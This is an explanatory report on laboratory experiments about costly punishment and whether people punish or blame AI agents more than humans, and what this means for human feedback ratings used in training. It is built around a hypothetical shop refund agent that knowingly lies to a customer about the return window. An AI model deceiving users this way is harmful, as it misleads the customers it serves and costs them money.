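# Will people punish AI agents, and what does punishment do to human feedback signals?

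## What is costly punishment, and how does human feedback train a model?

Costly punishment means giving up something of one's own to reduce what a wrongdoer has. Economists and psychologists study it with small sums of real money. They distinguish second-party punishment, by the victim, from third-party punishment, by an observer who lost nothing. Human feedback is the comparisons, scores and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that AI developers collect from people and use to train their models. The two topics overlap when a person has to grade an AI that has done something wrong.

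Suppose a clothing shop handles refunds through an AI agent, meaning a model that can look things up and take actions as well as chat. A customer asks whether they can still return a 60-dollar jacket they bought three weeks ago. The shop accepts returns for 30 days and, according to the log, the agent had just looked up that rule. It tells the customer that the limit is 14 days and offers a discount on the next purchase. The reply is quick, friendly and clear, but it is a lie, so it is a moral lapse (an act or answer by an AI that people see as wrong) and not just an error. Some days later, a rater has to score the exchange from 1 to 7. Raters are people whom the developer pays to compare or score model answers, usually under written guidelines. This rater has lost nothing because of the lie. How many points should the rater deduct for it, and will they deduct more than that?

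### Games in which punishing costs money

Most evidence on costly punishment comes from a few laboratory games. A player who cared only about money would never punish in any of these games, so any punishment needs another explanation.

The ultimatum game is the simplest example of costly punishment. Two strangers have to divide a sum of money, such as 10 dollars. One proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Rejecting an offer of 2 dollars therefore costs the responder 2 dollars and the proposer 8. *The nature of human altruism*, a 2003 review by Fehr and Fischbacher, reports that responders are very likely to reject offers below a quarter of the money. Proposers seem to expect this, since an even split is often the most common offer. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and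 colleagues, 2023) gives lower figures. It puts the usual rejection rate at around half for offers under 30 percent, and in its own laboratory experiment responders rejected a third of the 80–20 splits.

Buskens and colleagues also ran the game with one change, which let the proposer keep the money even after a rejection. Responders rejected 6.5 percent of unfair offers in this version, compared with 33.3 percent in the ordinary one, even though they reported more anger. They apparently rejected fewer offers because doing so no longer took anything from the proposer.

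In the public goods game, four players each hold 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whether they contributed or not. A player therefore always earns more by keeping a token, even though the group as a whole earns more if the player contributes it. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* shows that if all four give everything, each ends with 32 tokens, but if one gives nothing while the others give everything, the free-rider ends with 44 and the others with 24 each.

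The version with punishment adds a second stage. Players see what the others gave and can pay to take tokens away from them, typically one token for every three the target loses. In the example, the free-rider gained 12 tokens (44 instead of 32), so the three contributors could cancel that gain by spending four tokens between them, though each would prefer that somebody else paid.

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran the best-known test of this game in 2002. Their players went through six rounds without punishment and six with it, and never met the same person twice. Punishing a free-rider could therefore benefit only that player's later partners, but people still did it. Contributions fell over the rounds without punishment and rose when punishment was possible. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to negative emotions towards free-riders, an explanation that fits poorly with the later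 finding that angrier responders rejected less.

The third-party punishment game removes the victim's own grievance as a motive by having an observer do the punishing. An allocator holds 100 points and may give some to a recipient who has none. The observer holds 50 points and can spend them on punishing the allocator, who loses three points for each one spent. If the allocator gives nothing and the observer spends 10, the allocator ends with 70, the recipient still has nothing, and the observer ends with 40 and gets no benefit from the points spent.

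Fehr and Fischbacher's review reports that 55 percent of observers punished allocators who gave less than half. Their full 2004 account puts the share at roughly 60 percent for each transfer level below half. Only 22 of the 66 Zurich students who played were observers, so the difference amounts to about one person. Each observer stated in advance what they would do at every possible transfer, and the instructions referred to "deduction points" and never mentioned punishment. On average, observers spent 14 points on an allocator who gave nothing, which reduced that allocator's total by 42 points. The penalty shrank steadily as the transfer approached an even split.

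In a companion experiment, the observers watched a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each held 10 points and could keep them or give them to the other player, in which case the experimenter tripled the amount. Of 24 observers, 46 percent paid to punish a player who kept the points when the partner gave theirs away. Only 21 percent paid to punish the same choice when the partner also kept theirs.

Victims spend more on punishment than observers do. In another prisoner's dilemma, with 94 participants, victims and other partners spent an average of 8.4 points punishing a player who kept the money, while observers spent about 3.1 if that player's partner had cooperated. In *Norm Enforcement*, Carpenter and Matthews conclude from the 2004 results that third-party punishment was too weak to make selfishness unprofitable. An allocator who gave nothing kept 58 points after the average penalty, while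 one who shared equally kept 50. But each allocator faced only one observer, and two or three might have made giving nothing unprofitable.

### Who punishes, and whom

More than one laboratory has found that about half of observers punish. In *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2017) had 170 people play the observer, and 51 percent punished an allocator who gave nothing. Fourteen percent punished an allocator who split the money equally. Because some people punish even when the allocator has been fair, a study of whether people punish an AI for a lapse has to subtract this baseline.

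A second group of 170 people could spend their points on compensating the recipient instead. Around 70 percent did so when the allocator gave nothing or almost nothing, and they spent more than the punishers had. So a person who objects to an unfair act does not necessarily want the offender to suffer. A form for rating model answers doesn't let the rater compensate anyone, for example by sending the customer 60 dollars.

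People also punish others who did nothing wrong. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the public goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 places, from Boston to Muscat. Each group kept the same members and played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the places and made no significant difference in the other five. When punishment was available, players gave an average of 18 of their 20 tokens in Boston and 5.7 in Athens.

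Much of this spread is associated with what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, which is paying to punish people who gave as much as the punisher or more. In some places it was as harsh as the punishment of free-riders. People contributed less in places with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90 across the 16 places. Revenge is a likely motive, since players who had lost tokens in one round punished contributors more in the next, although the game never revealed who had punished whom. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and a relaxed view of tax evasion and fare-dodging. A penalty therefore reflects the punisher and the punisher's surroundings as well as the act. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports that punishment could also hold people to a norm of contributing in a variant of the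 game where contributing was inefficient for the group.

People may pay to punish others partly for the sake of their own reputation. Zhao and colleagues mention that people see third-party punishers as more trustworthy and reward them more often. Jillian Jordan and colleagues argued in 2016 that punishing on a stranger's behalf is a costly signal of trustworthiness. Players in the classic games were anonymous, so reputation can't have been a direct motive there, though a habit formed in front of others could carry over into the lab. Reputation could be a direct motive for a rater whose supervisor reviews the marks.

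Recent work on third-party punishment asks what increases or decreases it. *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment* (Xiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists anger, disgust, a strong sense of justice and the offender's selfish motive among the things that increase it. In the pilot experiment, 136 Chinese students imagined either a friend or a stranger dividing 100 yuan unfairly, and could spend their own money to punish that person. They punished friends less, even though the unfair split was identical. In a further experiment, participants were harder on a friend who had cheated another friend. Xiang and colleagues explain this by the threat observers feel when they think "I could be next". These were students responding to imagined scenes, but the effect of the offender's identity is reason to ask how people would punish a machine.

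### Does it happen outside the laboratory?

Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, raised the main doubt about this literature. Guala accepts the narrow reading of the games, that they measure a psychological tendency under controlled conditions, but finds little support for the wide reading, that they reproduce the mechanism that keeps people cooperating in real life. Anthropologists' accounts of small egalitarian societies offer no evidence that people there enforce cooperation through costly punishment, though experimental papers often claim otherwise. Historians' accounts instead describe institutions that coordinate punishment and keep the burden small for whoever carries it out.

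In *Fairness Without Punishment*, Henrich and Henrich ran the ultimatum and third-party games in two Fijian villages and with students at Emory University in Atlanta. The villagers were much less willing than the students to punish in both games, and most of them accepted offers of zero. Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, point out that inclusion and gains in status, not only sanctions, maintain norms.

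Guala's doubt probably matters less for AI ratings, because it concerns individuals who spend their own money to punish strangers. A rating operation is much closer to the institutions in his historical examples. Somebody organises it, the raters are paid, and a low mark costs them no more than a high one. People in the laboratory punish even when it costs them money, so it would be odd if they never did so when it is free. But this is an inference from the games, and a rater who is tired, indifferent or bound by rules may feel no urge to punish.

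### From a rating to a changed model

A language model is first trained to predict text. At that stage it can continue a prompt in many ways, some useful and some not, and developers use human judgements to make the useful ones more likely.

Developers usually start by collecting comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. In the refund case, the pair might be the friendly lie and a stiff reply that the customer has nine days left. Thousands of these choices make up the preference data. Raters can also score answers one at a time, as with the 1-to-7 mark, and developers can turn the scores into comparisons by checking which of two answers scored higher.

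Raters cannot read everything a model writes during training, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score that predicts how highly people would rate the answer. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they didn't choose. It can then score answers that no rater has read.

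The reward model can learn only from what is in the record, and a bare comparison contains two texts and a choice, but not the reason for the choice. If raters keep rejecting replies like the refund lie, the reward model may learn to give low scores to deceit. It may also give low scores to things that happened to accompany the deceit in the examples, such as a cheerful tone or the offer of a discount. Mild and furious preferences are also recorded the same way unless the form includes a question about strength.

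The developer then returns to the original model, now called the policy, which assigns probabilities to possible answers. The policy generates answers and the reward model scores them. Training makes the high-scoring answers slightly more probable and the low-scoring ones slightly less, and this process repeats many times. A separate constraint usually limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from the same human comparisons.

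User feedback, the reactions of people using the finished product, is messier. A customer presses thumbs down, complains, or closes the window. Usually there was only one answer, so there is nothing to compare it with, and many users press nothing. A developer can still train a reward model to predict whether users will press thumbs up or thumbs down and use its output alongside the other scores, or use the thumbs ratings to find bad conversations and send them to raters. Unlike the rater, the customer with the jacket is the second party, and second parties in the games punished far harder than observers. The games can't show whether this carries over to a thumbs-down button.

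Strictly speaking, a low mark is not costly punishment, because the rater gives up nothing to assign it and the agent has no tokens to lose. A free-rider who loses tokens can also choose how to respond. Herrmann and colleagues saw some contribute more, some carry on as before, and some take revenge on contributors. A policy in training has no such choice, because the training procedure uses the marks directly to change it, even when they are too harsh.

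### Too harsh compared with what?

Calling a penalty excessive requires a standard for what it should have been. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who kept the money gained 10 points by doing so, deprived the partner of 30, and lost about 25 when the partner could punish. That penalty is severe compared with the player's gain but somewhat lenient compared with the partner's loss.

Over-penalising an AI means penalising a lapse more than a stated baseline warrants. This report uses three baselines: the penalty a human would get for the same act, the penalty the rating guidelines call for, and the harm done. For example, if the rater gives the refund exchange a 1, that score over-penalises the AI if it is harsher than the chosen baseline warrants.

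To apply the human baseline, researchers would show the same transcript to similar raters and tell them that a shop clerk wrote it. If they give the clerk a 3, the agent has lost two points for being an AI. The comparison only works if nothing else differs, which is hard to ensure because raters may assume that a clerk was confused or under pressure from a manager, but not make similar assumptions about software.

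Judging the same score by the guidelines may lead to a different conclusion. If they require the lowest score for any deliberate deception, a 1 is correct, and the 3 that raters gave the clerk would be too lenient for an AI. If they set the score for such answers at 2, the rater's 1 is one point too low. If raters are told only that honesty is important, there is no set score to compare the 1 with, and two careful raters could differ by several points without either breaking a rule.

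Harm is the hardest of the three to judge. The customer might check the receipt, find the 30-day rule and return the jacket the next morning, having lost a few minutes. Or the customer might believe the agent and lose the use of 60 dollars. The transcript is identical either way, so the rater has to guess. Harm also depends on scale. One clerk can tell this lie to a few customers a day, while an agent that answers every chat could tell it to thousands in a week. If raters mark the agent lower for that reason, they over-penalise it by the human baseline, but perhaps not by the harm baseline.

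The guidelines can also set penalties that are out of proportion to the harm. A developer worried about bad publicity might prescribe the lowest mark for every false statement, including a harmless one about the colour of a button. A rater who follows that rule exactly will always penalise harmless errors more than the harm baseline justifies, and an audit that checks raters against the guidelines won't detect the problem.

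## Do people pay to punish AI agents that act unfairly?

Comparing how people punish machines and humans requires an experiment in which a person and a machine do the same unfair thing and participants can pay to punish either. Surveys of blame can't replace such an experiment because respondents don't have to pay to assign blame. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) ran a large experiment of this kind, reported in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, and found that people punished bots about as often as humans. Results from other experiments with paid punishment vary on whether people punish humans or machines more, but the differences tend to be small.

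### A bot and a person who keep all the money

Makovi and colleagues recruited 7,917 people for five studies through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their game adds a stage to the third-party punishment game, following Jillian Jordan's earlier work on punishment as a signal of trustworthiness. A helper has some money and either splits it equally with a beneficiary who has none or keeps it all. A punisher sees this choice and, if the helper keeps everything, can give up a quarter of their own money to make the helper lose half. A fourth player, the trustor, then learns what the helper or the punisher did and decides how much money to send that player. The experimenters triple this amount, and the recipient chooses how much to return, so sending more shows more trust.

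A bot could play any role except the trustor. Participants saw either "MTurk worker" with a picture of a person or "Bot" with a picture of a robot. Because bots have no use for money, Makovi and colleagues first asked 299 people what they thought bots wanted. Most disagreed that bots feel a desire for money (an average rating of 26 out of 100, compared with 83 for humans), but they tended to agree that bots act as if they prefer to have it (65). A bot that keeps all the money can therefore look selfish even to people who don't think it feels any desire for money.

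The second study had 3,761 participants and used real payments. When a bot kept everything, 42 percent of the people who could punish it paid to do so, compared with 48 percent when a human kept everything. About 310 people made each decision, and a gap this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.173).

The confidence interval for the human punishment rate minus the bot rate runs from −2.4 to 13.2 percentage points. This is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, and a negative difference would mean that people punish bots more. The data are therefore evidence against people punishing bots more often than humans by more than about two and a half points, but people might really punish humans 13 points more often. This doesn't prove equal treatment, but it is fairly strong evidence that people in this game were not keener to punish a bot than a person.

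The study was also large enough to detect bigger effects. When a human refused to share with a bot, only 27 percent of participants who could pay to punish the human did so, 21 percentage points fewer than when the human refused to share with a person. By contrast, people were almost as willing to pay to punish an unfair bot as an unfair human.

Punishing a selfish bot improved the punisher's reputation about as much as punishing a selfish human. Trustors sent 19 percentage points more of their money to people who had punished a selfish bot than to people who hadn't. The gain for punishing a selfish human was 21 points, and the interval for the difference runs from −5.1 to 8.3. The paper's introduction and discussion describe the gain from punishing bots as smaller, but its test doesn't support this. The gain was clearly smaller, at 5 points, when people punished a human who had refused to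 share with a bot.

In a third study, participants said whether punishers ought to punish, but nobody paid to punish anyone. They endorsed punishment most often when the selfish helper was a bot. People may therefore judge bots more harshly than they punish them when they have to pay, and a rater's mark is closer to an opinion than to paid punishment.

Punishers in this study could choose whether to punish but not how much to take, so the results don't show whether people would take more from a bot than from a human. Makovi and colleagues also recorded punishment only for helpers who kept everything, so there is no baseline for how often people punish a bot that shares.

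### Rejecting a machine's offer

In the ultimatum game, the punisher is the person who received the bad offer. A responder who rejects it gives up the offered money, whether the proposer is a person or a machine.

Older experiments found that people were more lenient with computers. In the best-known one, which Alan Sanfey and colleagues ran in 2003, responders rejected more unequal offers from a human than from a computer, according to *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*. They also rejected many of the computer's offers, although no person would have received the larger share. That is odd if people reject offers to take money away from the proposer, as Buskens and colleagues' results suggest. Some responders may treat the computer as if it had something to lose, and others may hate getting the smaller share.

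Dunn, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity*, found a similar difference with 51 people in Britain. Each participant responded to 20 offers to split £10. Half the offers were equal splits, and the rest gave the participant £3, £2 or £1. Participants believed that earlier players had made half of the offers and that a computer had generated the other half at random, though the experimenters had set them all. Participants rejected more of the unfair offers when they thought a human had made them (p = 0.04), and they remembered feeling angrier about those offers.

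The sample was small, and the result depends somewhat on the method of analysis. When Dunn and colleagues analysed the decisions one by one, people still rejected human offers more often overall. If people were punishing unfairness in particular, this gap should be larger for unfair offers than for fair ones, but in this analysis it was no longer significantly larger.

Experiments with large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, had different results. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,905 people in the United Kingdom who played five games for money, including the ultimatum game. ChatGPT sometimes made the decision for one of the two players, but that player still received the money. Responders stated the lowest offer out of 10 units that they would accept from the person and from ChatGPT.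 The average minimum was 4.12 units for the person and 4.17 for ChatGPT (p = 0.027).

This is only weak evidence that people punish LLMs more, although several later papers cite it for that claim. A difference of 0.05 units would result if one responder in twenty asked for one more unit and everyone else treated the two proposers alike. Dvorak and colleagues corrected their eight main tests for the risk of chance findings, but this comparison was not among them.

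The stronger evidence that people treat AI more harshly comes from *Inequity aversion toward AI counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025). According to the summary in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), participants played the ultimatum game repeatedly. They were more likely to reject offers of less than half when these came from an AI, and less likely to reject offers of more than half. They also reported more negative emotions after unfair offers from an AI. The rejections are harder to interpret because the game was repeated. A responder who expects more offers may turn one down to get a better one later, especially if they think the AI learns from rejections. Participants also don't seem very attached to equal splits with an AI, since they were more willing to accept more than half from one.

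Fu and colleagues' own experiment found no difference in how often people accepted unfair opening offers from humans and from AI. Their 78 participants in Osaka bargained over 100 points with another person or with GPT-5.4, a recent OpenAI model. The first player made an offer, and the second could accept it or reject it and make a counteroffer, with at most three offers. Delay reduced the value of a deal, so in the second stage each agreed point was worth only 0.6 points to the first player and 0.4 to the second. Responders accepted 85.3 percent of the unfair opening offers from humans and 86.0 percent of those from GPT-5.4.

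In the same data, all 18 responders who rejected GPT-5.4's opening offer went on to propose a deal worth less to them than the one they had turned down, compared with 11 of the 15 who rejected a person's offer. The difference is significant (p = 0.033), but it probably reflects what the AI offered more than any extra desire to punish it. GPT-5.4 opened with exactly 40 points in 128 of 130 cases, and a responder can't gain by rejecting 40 points because even all 100 points would be worth only 40 to them one stage later. Human offers varied more, and some were low enough that responders could gain by rejecting them.

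Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), however, found in *Ultimatum Bargaining* that people generally did not distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents. The European's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI* describes a University College Dublin study in which one player offered the other 10 cents out of a dollar. Participants who believed the offer came from an AI were significantly more likely to accept it, which matches the leniency toward computers found in earlier studies.

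### Is it acceptable to reject a machine's offer?

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied the norms behind these decisions in two experiments with 2,658 people. Participants judged how socially appropriate an action was, and earned a bonus if their answer matched the most common one. This method rewards people for describing the shared norm and gives them little reason to make themselves look good, but it doesn't measure what they would do with their own money.

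In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged whether a responder should reject each possible offer out of 10. On average, they found it more appropriate to reject an LLM's offers than a person's, as the abstract reports. The whole effect came from offers of 6 or more, where the LLM was giving away most of the money belonging to the person it was acting for. Judgments did not differ significantly for offers from 0 to 4, so the average result does not support the claim that people favor harsher punishment for LLMs that make unfairly low offers.

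Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people see such generosity as unfair to the person who delegated the decision to the LLM. But rejecting the offer doesn't help that person. If the LLM offers 8 out of 10 and the responder refuses, the person loses the remaining 2. A desire to punish a greedy machine can't explain the judgement, because the offer is generous.

The first experiment used the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say. In it, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated 8 of the 11 possible splits as less appropriate when an LLM chose them than when a human did. They rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice for both, but about 0.20 points lower for the LLM, on a scale from −1 to 1. The rating for giving the other player 2 out of 10 was 0.17 points lower. If people objected mainly to an LLM's unfairness, the selfish split should have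 lost more than the equal one, so some of the disapproval must concern the use of an LLM for the decision at all. A rater who disliked AI in customer service might likewise mark down the refund agent even when it quoted the 30-day rule correctly.

### What could explain the conflict?

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so the table includes only those that can be compared fairly clearly. It counts the two AI conditions of the Osaka experiment separately.

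| Experiment | Who or what makes the machine's offer | Who receives the machine's share | Reaction to its low offers, compared with a person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanfey and colleagues | A computer | Nobody | Fewer rejections |
| Dunn and colleagues | A computer, supposedly at random | Nobody named | Fewer rejections |
| Dvorak and colleagues | ChatGPT | The player it decides for | Very slightly higher demands |
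| Fu and colleagues, AI only | GPT-5.4 | Nobody | No detectable difference |
| Fu and colleagues, with a possible beneficiary | GPT-5.4 | Possibly another participant | Fewer rejections |
| Niszczota and Antoniou | An LLM | The player it decides for | Rejection about equally acceptable |

Participants' country explains little of the variation in results. Dunn's and Dvorak's participants all lived in the United Kingdom, but the two studies found differences in opposite directions. The American and Japanese samples showed no detectable difference, either for low offers when the AI acted alone or for the person who had delegated to it.

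The passage of time is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the machines changed as well as the people. Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to be the reason. In Osaka, 86 percent of participants used ChatGPT regularly, and they treated GPT-5.4's offers much like a person's. Dvorak and colleagues found that earlier experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce people's adverse reactions across the five games. Separating the effect of time from that of the machine would require giving today's participants the random computer offers used in 2012.

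A more promising explanation for the earlier leniency toward computers is that Dunn's computer didn't choose anything. A random draw can't treat someone unfairly, even if it gives them a bad deal. According to Niszczota and Antoniou, Sanfey and colleagues explained their own result similarly, arguing that a low offer is less insulting from a computer because computers lack agency and intent. An LLM at least reads the rules and selects an offer, so punishing it makes more sense.

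This would explain why leniency shrinks when an LLM takes over, but not why anyone would be harsher on an LLM than on a person. The Dublin result also counts against it, since people there were lenient with a supposed AI. So does Ozkes and colleagues' finding that people generally responded in the same way to an algorithm that imitated human behaviour, one that maximised its earnings and one that came without an explanation.

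In at least one experiment, whether people rejected unfair offers from an AI depended on who received the money. In the last condition in Osaka, each participant had a 50 percent chance that their payment would depend on the earnings of an AI that had bargained with someone else. Rejecting an AI's offer could therefore take money from another participant. Acceptance of unfair offers rose from 86.0 to 97.6 percent. Fu and colleagues told participants only that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, not that rejecting an offer could reduce someone else's. Their test also treats every response as independent, though each of the 26 people in a condition gave several. Still, the rise is large, and it also appears in a regression that controls for the offers and personal characteristics.

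Dvorak's responders were slightly harsher on ChatGPT even though a person received its share. This may fit with the Osaka result if people care about who is responsible for the offer. The person who might benefit in Osaka was an uninvolved participant, whereas in Dvorak's experiment it was the player whose decision ChatGPT had taken over, in some conditions by that player's choice. People may spare a bystander and still be willing to hurt someone who let a machine make the offer. Niszczota and Gruetzner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, did find that people pay to punish others for using LLMs. But Niszczota and Antoniou's participants did not think it more acceptable to reject a low offer when someone had delegated the offer to an LLM, so this explanation is only a guess.

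Ozkes and colleagues report that people were more willing to "forgo higher payoffs" when an algorithm's earnings went to a human. This doesn't settle the question either, because their abstract doesn't separate proposers from responders. Proposers can forgo money by making more generous offers, while responders can forgo it by rejecting offers as punishment.

The refund case from the previous section resembles the experiments with a beneficiary, because the shop keeps the 60 dollars when its agent lies. A customer who punishes the agent may be trying to punish the shop, and in the games it is hard to take money from an AI that acts for someone without also taking it from that person.

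People may also be more likely to treat humans and machines differently when they respond to both, because the comparison draws attention to the difference. Dunn's and Dvorak's participants responded to both. Makovi and colleagues and Fu and colleagues showed each participant only one kind of wrongdoer or proposer, and neither found a significant difference in how often people punished unfair acts by machines and by humans, except in the Osaka condition with a possible beneficiary. Niszczota and Antoniou also used separate groups, with mixed results. People found it about equally acceptable to reject a low offer from either, but they rated selfish splits as less appropriate when an LLM chose them. The Dublin study doesn't fit the pattern, because it found more leniency towards the AI even though it seems to have compared separate groups. If the pattern holds elsewhere, it matters for training,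 because raters who see only AI answers have no human answer beside them to remind them of the difference.

There is good evidence that people will pay to punish a machine, but only weak evidence that they will pay more to punish it than to punish a person. The evidence that they will pay more comes mainly from Borthakur and colleagues' repeated game, since the effect in Dvorak's much larger experiment is tiny. In most of these studies, the only unfair act was keeping too much money. None of them had an AI lie to a participant, as the refund agent did, so they provide little evidence about how people would pay to punish deceit.

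### The "machine penalty" is mostly a refusal to cooperate

Researchers call people's tendency to cooperate less with partners they believe are machines than with those they believe are human the "machine penalty". Despite the name, this differs from punishment because someone who withholds cooperation usually keeps money for themselves, while someone who punishes gives money up. Withholding cooperation can still leave the partner worse off, but it doesn't show that people are willing to pay for that outcome.

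Dvorak and colleagues found that participants were less generous towards ChatGPT than towards humans when this saved them money, but hardly any harsher when harshness cost them money. In the trust game, 74 percent of participants trusted a human with their money and 62 percent trusted ChatGPT. The cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma was 56 percent with a human and 49 percent with ChatGPT. In the ultimatum game, proposers offered a human 4.81 units and ChatGPT 4.53. This drop of 0.28 was more than five times the change in the minimum that responders demanded.

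Makovi and colleagues found the same thing in the 2023 game, where 86 percent of helpers shared with a human beneficiary and 59 percent with a bot. The bots had done nothing wrong, so the helpers can't have been punishing them.

Fu and colleagues report that in a 2022 experiment by Erlei and colleagues, many responders preferred a human opponent to an autonomous AI even when the choice cost them money. These responders paid to avoid the AI, but their payment took nothing away from it, so this is not costly punishment by the definition used here.

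*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) studied punishment and cooperation together by having nearly 2,000 people play the public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. The researchers told some participants that their three partners were humans and others that they were machines, but everyone was human. This deception kept participants from reacting to differences in how real bots and people might play.

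Some groups saw only the total contributed. Others also saw what each player gave, and in some of those groups players could then pay to reward each other, to punish each other, or to do either. When people saw only the total, they contributed between 2.4 and 4.0 tokens less with supposed machines than with supposed humans (95 percent interval). When they could punish, contributions rose in both kinds of group, but a gap of 1.0 to 4.2 tokens remained. Rewards alone didn't remove the gap either. With both options, the gap was no longer detectable (interval −1.5 to 2.3).

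Makovi and colleagues came up with a possible explanation after seeing the data, and they call it exploratory. When only rewards were available, people who had received two or three from supposed machines tended to give less in the next round, as if testing whether they would still be rewarded. They stopped doing this once their partners could also punish them.

The most direct evidence is how often people punished. Each group had 240 opportunities to punish over the 20 rounds, and participants used 2 to 3 percent of them on supposed humans and about 4 percent on supposed machines. This difference, at most twofold, is weak evidence that people are more willing to punish machines, because punishment was so rare that the statistical model of it produced no estimate. A simpler explanation for the higher rate is that people who thought they were playing with machines contributed less, so their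 groups contained more behaviour to punish. A fair comparison would measure how often people punished the same low contribution in each kind of group.

These rates are far below the 42 percent in the 2023 study mainly because the 240 opportunities in the public goods game include all the times a partner had contributed well. In the 2023 study, every punisher was deciding about a helper who had kept everything.

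Having one AI in a group seems to affect cooperation much less than having only machines as partners. In *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) grouped three people with one scripted bot and told some groups that the bot was a human and others that it was an AI. Their 236 participants played ten rounds with 100 tokens each. The label made no significant difference to contributions, and a difference of more than about four tokens would fit the data poorly. In the 2025 experiment, participants who were told that only one or two of their partners were machines also cooperated about as much as those who believed their group was fully human.

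Mutzner's experiment shows that people go on cooperating in a group that includes a bot, but it doesn't test whether they punish an AI free-rider as they punish a human one. In some groups the bot contributed nothing in any round, but participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who was free-riding, and the rules gave them no way to punish anyone. The bot's strategy had no significant effect on what the others gave.

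In the 2025 experiment, participants' treatment of supposed humans and supposed machines differed much more in rewards than in punishments. When participants could only reward, they rewarded supposed humans at 73 percent of opportunities and supposed machines at 47 percent. When they could also punish, the reward rates were 46 and 31 percent. Lower contributions in the machine groups may also account for part of this gap. But withholding a reward saved the player money, and someone who saw only the rewards could easily mistake that saving for a harsh judgement of the machines.

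## Do people judge a moral lapse more harshly when an AI commits it?

People usually don't judge a moral lapse more harshly when an AI commits it. Researchers have tested this by describing the same wrong act to different people, telling some that a person did it and others that an AI did. In most of these comparisons, people blame the AI less, often much less, but judge the act itself about equally wrong. They are harsher on AI mainly when a machine injures someone by accident, and in some dilemmas about whom to save.

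Participants in such studies read a short description, called a vignette, and answer on a scale. Like raters, they judge something that has already happened, and they lose nothing by answering harshly.

### Less blame for nearly the same wrong

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, gave 3,315 Americans a story about a harmful offence in medicine or in war. The offender was an AI program, a robot or a human, and worked either alone or under supervision. Each participant read one version and answered on a four-point scale, which must have run from 0 to 3 because some averages fall below 1. Participants held AI programs and robots less responsible than humans (1.48 against 2.34) and wished to punish them less (1.42 against 2.41). Offenders who worked alone scored higher than supervised ones, but supervision mattered far less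 than whether the offender was human.

People want to punish machines, but on average much less than they want to punish humans. They also disagree more about machines: the standard deviation of the wish to punish was 1.28 for machines and 0.82 for humans. The figure for machines is higher than it would be if equal numbers of people had picked 0, 1, 2 and 3, so many participants must have wanted no punishment and many others the maximum.

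The order of the questions may have exaggerated the gap. Before reading the story, participants in the machine group had to say whether punishing machines achieves anything and whether machines should own assets. Those in the human group went straight to the story. The extra questions could have reminded people how odd it is to punish software. They probably don't explain a gap of a third of the scale, especially as other studies without this problem found a gap in the same direction.

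Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, took real encounters in which people felt that an AI had done something wrong and wrote nearly identical versions with a human offender. Participants judged the humans more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy than the AIs. The result was the same in a second experiment, where also seeing the contrasting version made no significant difference. This counts against the idea, suggested by the games with money, that people treat humans and machines differently mainly when they see both.

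In *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, Maninger and Shank (2022) tested whether the kind of wrong affects how differently people judge AIs and humans. They wrote 18 scenarios covering harm, unfairness, betrayal, subversion (defying an authority), degradation and oppression. In one, a kiosk at a weight-loss centre comments on how fat a woman looks in her jeans. In another, a phone assistant bribes a contractor to get served first. In the main experiment, 281 participants read either the AI versions or the human versions.

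On a five-point scale, participants gave the AIs' acts an average wrongness rating of 3.41 and the humans' acts 3.56, a small but statistically significant difference. The average blame ratings were 2.34 for AIs and 3.88 for humans. Participants thought the AIs had much less power to change the outcome, and they called 44 percent of the AIs' acts and 82 percent of the humans' acts intentional. The wording of one pair of scenarios contributed a little to this, since the human referee makes bad calls "intentionally" and the robot referee just makes them. But one uneven pair can't account for an average blame gap of one and a half points across all 18 pairs.

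Wrongness is a judgement of the act, and blame is a judgement of whoever did it. A rater who scores the refund agent's reply from 1 to 7 is judging the reply, which is closer to judging wrongness. If Maninger and Shank's averages carried over to ratings, the rater would score the agent's lie almost as low as the same lie from a shop clerk, even while thinking that the agent "couldn't help it". Low blame scores therefore don't imply that raters will be lenient.

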